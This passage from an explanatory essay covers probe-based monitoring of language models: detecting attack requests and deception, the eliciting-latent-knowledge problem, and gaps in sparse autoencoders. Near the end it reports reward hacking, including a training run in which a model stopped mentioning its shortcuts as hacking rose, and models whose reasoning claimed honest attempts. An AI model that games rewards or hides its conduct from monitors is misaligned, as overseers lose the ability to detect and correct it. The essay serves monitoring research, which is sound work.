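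| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% |

(An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token.)

The plain linear probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in an attack request scores +10 and each of 900,000 tokens of code scores −1. The average is −0.999, compared with −1 for the code alone, and no practical threshold separates the two. But a ten-token window inside the request averages +10.

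The running-average probe's linear weights come from the same kind of training, and only its way of combining the tokens' scores is different, yet it missed 1.73 per cent of these attacks. The property was therefore still in the activations, but the averaging made it hard to read. Taking the highest score makes false alarms more likely, because a harmless prompt of a million tokens has a million chances to cross the threshold. The running-average probe wrongly flagged 13.55 per cent of the long harmless prompts and 75.41 per cent of harmless conversations about security.

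Kramár and colleagues chose the probe with ten-token windows for further experiments. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but was 22 times as expensive, partly because the activations didn't fit in the processors' memory.

The chosen probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks that unfold over a conversation, although its training data included conversations of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models they tested, but in their results that probe has a weighted error of 2.50 per cent, compared with 2.04 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

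When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. If 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, a million requests contain 100 attacks. At its rates for short prompts, the chosen probe would catch about 91 of them and also flag about 7,000 harmless requests, so only about 1 flagged request in 78 would be an attack.

One approach is a cascade in which a probe scores each request first. The system accepts requests that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. A cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty ranges for most settings overlapped.

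### Detecting deception

Deception is a property of the model's behaviour rather than of the prompt, and it is harder to label reliably than a request for help with an attack. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, had Llama and Qwen models write honest and deceptive arguments about factual questions, then trained linear probes to distinguish them. The probes' accuracy was no better than chance for models with 1.5 billion weights, 70 to 80 per cent for models with more than 7 billion, and above 90 per cent for versions trained to reason step by step.

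A small model may not have learned which answer is correct. Its activations would then contain no information about the truth to contrast with its output, so the failure on small models doesn't show that they erased anything.

Boxo and colleagues also removed the direction a probe found, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until the probes failed. They found about 20 usable directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in some larger models. A monitor therefore doesn't depend on one fragile direction. But some of the directions may track things that merely accompany deceptive arguments, such as wording, and wouldn't help detect a different kind of deception.

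*AgentDecept* (2026) covers a more realistic case, in which language models use tools to carry out tasks under pressure. The researchers trained probes to detect falsification and other kinds of deception, and tested them on records of Gemini's actions. The falsification probe had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 per cent of the records that contained falsification when the threshold was set to flag 2 per cent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 per cent when it was set to flag 1 per cent.

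These figures are compatible because AUC is the average detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100 per cent. The range below 1 per cent can contribute at most 0.01 to AUC, yet a monitor that checks millions of turns has to work in that range. The false-positive rate here is also per turn, so a 2 per cent rate would flag about a third of harmless 20-turn records at least once if errors are independent.

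The researchers replayed Gemini's records through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations instead of Gemini's. The result shows that GLM's activations distinguish a record of falsification from an honest one. This can help an overseer check records, but it doesn't show whether Gemini represented what it was doing as deceptive.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Better data can fix many of these failures. In 2021 Paul Christiano and colleagues described a problem that ordinary data may not fix, called eliciting latent knowledge. A model may represent both what is true and what a person would believe, and a probe trained on people's labels may detect what a person would believe instead of what is true.

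Suppose a model manages a warehouse and receives data from cameras, scales and door sensors. The overseer wants to know whether the stock is really there (T). Staff label the training examples by watching the camera footage, so each label records whether the stock appears to be there (H). The model may well represent both, because T helps it predict what the scales will show and H helps it predict what the staff will report.

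If the footage is always accurate in training, T and H never differ. A probe that reads either one gets every label right, and the data give no reason to prefer one over the other. If a thief then covers a camera with a photograph of full shelves, T is "no" but H is "yes", so a probe that reads H indicates that nothing is wrong.

A larger training set of the same kind may make this worse. If the camera misleads the staff in 1 case in 100, a probe that reads H matches every label, while one that reads T matches only 99 per cent of them. Training then favours the wrong probe, which also looks better because its test score is perfect.

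A shuffled-label control wouldn't reveal the mistake, because H is in the activations and does predict the labels. Checking that the model uses the information wouldn't reveal it either, since the model may use H whenever it writes to the staff. The labels in *AgentDecept* have the same weakness, because they record falsification as a judge saw it, so the probe learned to treat any deception that fooled the judge as honest.

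Training can also make H the easier of the two to read. A language model is trained to predict what people write, which directly rewards it for representing what they believe. Where people are usually mistaken, representing the truth may not help it much to predict their next word.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, has argued that interpretability could help here because it may not need labels that separate the two. Someone could examine the features a classifier relies on and remove those that represent the wrong thing. Marks and colleagues did this with a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies and had come to rely on gender. They found and removed the gender features without using examples labelled to isolate gender. But deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed.

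In the same discussion, another researcher doubted that the problem would arise in practice if people put as much effort into creating suitable data as into interpretability. This seems plausible for the warehouse. The overseer could secretly cover some of the cameras, record whether the stock was there, and train the probe on the true labels. This method doesn't help with facts that nobody can check, and a probe trained on staged tricks might still follow H on a kind of trick that nobody had thought to stage.

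### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Marks's approach depends on features that people can inspect, which usually come from a sparse autoencoder. This tool rebuilds each list of activations x from a few of the directions it has learned. If x̂ is the rebuilt list, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

or a similar expression. The tool thus has a training objective of its own, and this objective rewards features for how much of the activations they rebuild, regardless of whether an overseer cares about them.

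Suppose the directions are at right angles. Using a feature of strength s reduces the squared error by s² and adds λ to the penalty, so it is worthwhile only if s² is greater than λ. A feature with a tenth of another's strength reduces the error by only a hundredth as much. Such an objective would tend to drop features like the faint but fully used ones that Lampinen and colleagues found in small networks.

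In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used linear regression to predict the reconstruction error, x − x̂, of existing autoencoders from the original activations of two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. The regression explained 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. A linear probe explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the error's squared norm.

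Engels and colleagues infer that the autoencoders mostly fail to learn some large groups of directions. Larger autoencoders had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. In the middle layers, with the number of active features held fixed, the part of the error that linear regression couldn't predict stayed about the same size as the autoencoders grew. Larger autoencoders may therefore still not recover all the missing information.

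Engels and colleagues also found that when they ran the model on rebuilt activations, both the predictable and the unpredictable parts of the reconstruction error made it worse at predicting text, roughly in proportion to their size. They didn't identify what information the error contains, so these results don't show that it contains anything an overseer would want.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether probes could detect one such fact, whether a user has harmful intent. They trained the probes at layer 20 of a 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 chat model on 4,046 examples. Their out-of-distribution test used 3,850 examples from other collections, including unfamiliar jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's safeguards). Some examples contained harmful text but made a harmless request, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capitals.

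A linear probe on the original activations had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar test. Smith and colleagues then trained a linear probe on an autoencoder's reconstructions of those activations. Its AUC was only 0.0018 lower on familiar data but 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar test, where the chance of ranking a harmless request above a harmful one rose from less than 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent. An overseer who compared the probes only on familiar data would have missed nearly all of this loss.

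Training the autoencoder further on chat data reduced the loss on the unfamiliar test to 0.039. A probe that used only one of the autoencoder's features couldn't fit even the training data well. Probes with about 20 features could, but they did worse than the plain linear probe on unfamiliar requests.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no properties that ranged from whether one sentence logically follows from another to which sport an athlete plays. For each property, they used validation data to choose the best of several probing methods, once with autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without. Including the autoencoder probes slightly lowered the average test score. The probes also didn't help on average when there were few examples, unequal classes or wrong labels, and they often did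 worse than ordinary logistic regression on inputs unlike the training data.

These probes used at most 128 of an autoencoder's features, so a poor score could come from information the autoencoder lost or from features the probe didn't use. Marks made a similar objection to the DeepMind results, arguing that a probe limited to a few features might not do better on unfamiliar data even if the autoencoder captured everything in the activations. On this view, such a test is weak evidence about whether the autoencoder is complete. A member of the DeepMind team replied that overseers care about harmful intent, so the result still counts against autoencoders if plain probes detect that intent and autoencoder probes don't.

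Marks's objection doesn't apply to the test with rebuilt activations, because the probe in that test could use every feature. The test is the clearest evidence that the autoencoder lost information, though it covered only one property and one kind of probe.

Autoencoders did help the DeepMind team find a flaw in its data that nobody had labelled. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and the team found that only the harmless collection contained questions. They corrected this before training the final probes, so the autoencoder contributed to the linear probe's success. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws with plain probes by looking at which ordinary texts scored highest.

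One remedy is to change the autoencoder's objective. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by Kantamneni's team, warns that a low reconstruction error may not mean an autoencoder is useful. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a term to the objective that is meant to preserve the information that can be recovered from the activations. In a pilot test on 113 labelled tasks, the new autoencoder did no better than an ordinary one with almost the same reconstruction error and number of active features. The pilot covered only one pair of autoencoders for a small model, so the idea may still work elsewhere.

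Changing a tool's training data can also produce misleading results. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an autoencoder on solutions that had received high or low rewards, hoping to find features of good reasoning. Some of its features separated the two groups, but largely by whether the solution was complete. For example, 99 per cent of the high-reward solutions had a boxed final answer, compared with 69 per cent of the others. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text didn't separate the groups at all. The study is small, but it shows how a tool can pick up whatever its training data makes prominent.

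### When a penalty reaches the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read this text without a probe. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (a form of reward hacking) accidentally applied to this reasoning as well.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

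An overseer who counted suspicious words would have seen the count fall steeply while the behaviour got worse. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26 per cent, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled.

A model can avoid the penalty either by giving up a shortcut or by no longer writing about it. Giving up the shortcut also loses the reward it earns, so training can favour the change in wording. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. That is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in such mentions, though this was a small run and not part of any released model.

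A penalty can have a similar effect even when it isn't aimed at shortcuts. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models learned to hack their tasks during reinforcement learning. When the researchers added the usual penalty for drifting from the original model's token probabilities, the models still hacked, but their reasoning described an honest attempt at the task, possibly because the original models would rarely have written out a plan to cheat and the penalty therefore discouraged such plans.

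Both results concern text, not activations. The Gemini figures don't show whether a probe could still have detected the unmentioned shortcuts. The penalty scored what the model wrote, and the model may still have represented the shortcut internally because it needed that information to carry it out. Testing this would require fitting probes before and after such a run.

### Comparing practical measures

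An overseer who worries about losing a property has several options, and the evidence for them comes from very different settings.

| Measure | Best evidence | Added cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine the tokens' scores differently | Missed attacks in long prompts fell from 87.88% to 3.03% (Kramár and colleagues) | Very little | Only helps if the property is readable at some tokens |
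| Read several layers | Some beliefs were readable only from all the layers together (Shai and colleagues) | More activations to store and more probe weights to fit | Tested on a very small transformer |
| Keep a frozen encoder | False positives for images from other domains fell from 25.8% to 2.5% (Yang, Kar and colleagues) | A second network has to process every input | Can't reveal what the working model has inferred |
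| Add an objective | GRM gained 6.4 points on unfamiliar comparisons (Yang, Ding and colleagues) | Retraining the model | Better scores don't prove that more facts survived |
| Send doubtful cases to a language model | Lower error than the language model alone, at a fiftieth of its cost (Kramár and colleagues) | Depends on how many cases are doubtful | Uncertainty ranges overlap |

Changing how a probe combines its scores is the obvious first step, because it doesn't change the model and has the largest measured effect on a system close to one in use. Reading several layers has weaker direct support, but there are good reasons to try it. Palit and colleagues found that in Gemma-2-2B, the score of a truthfulness probe rose most sharply at layer 14 and that of a toxicity probe at layer 22. In a small Llama model, those layers were 1 and 14. A layer that works well for one monitor may therefore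 work badly for another, and the best layer has to be found again for each model. With only a few labelled examples, testing layers one at a time is probably safer than giving a single probe all of them, because the extra inputs make it easier for the probe to fit noise.

A frozen encoder protects facts about the input most dependably, since later training can't change it. The test on *AgentDecept* in effect extended this idea to behaviour by using GLM, a separate model, to read Gemini's records. Such a reader can assess only what the records contain, so it can't replace a probe on the working model for finding out what that model has concluded but not written.

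Of these measures, only an added objective trains the model to keep a fact, and it has to be in place before or during training. A general objective, such as rebuilding the input or predicting text, needs no labels but may fail to preserve a rare or faint property. An objective that names the property avoids this problem, but if people supply the labels, it rewards the model for representing what they believe. In the warehouse, that would strengthen H and might leave T unchanged.
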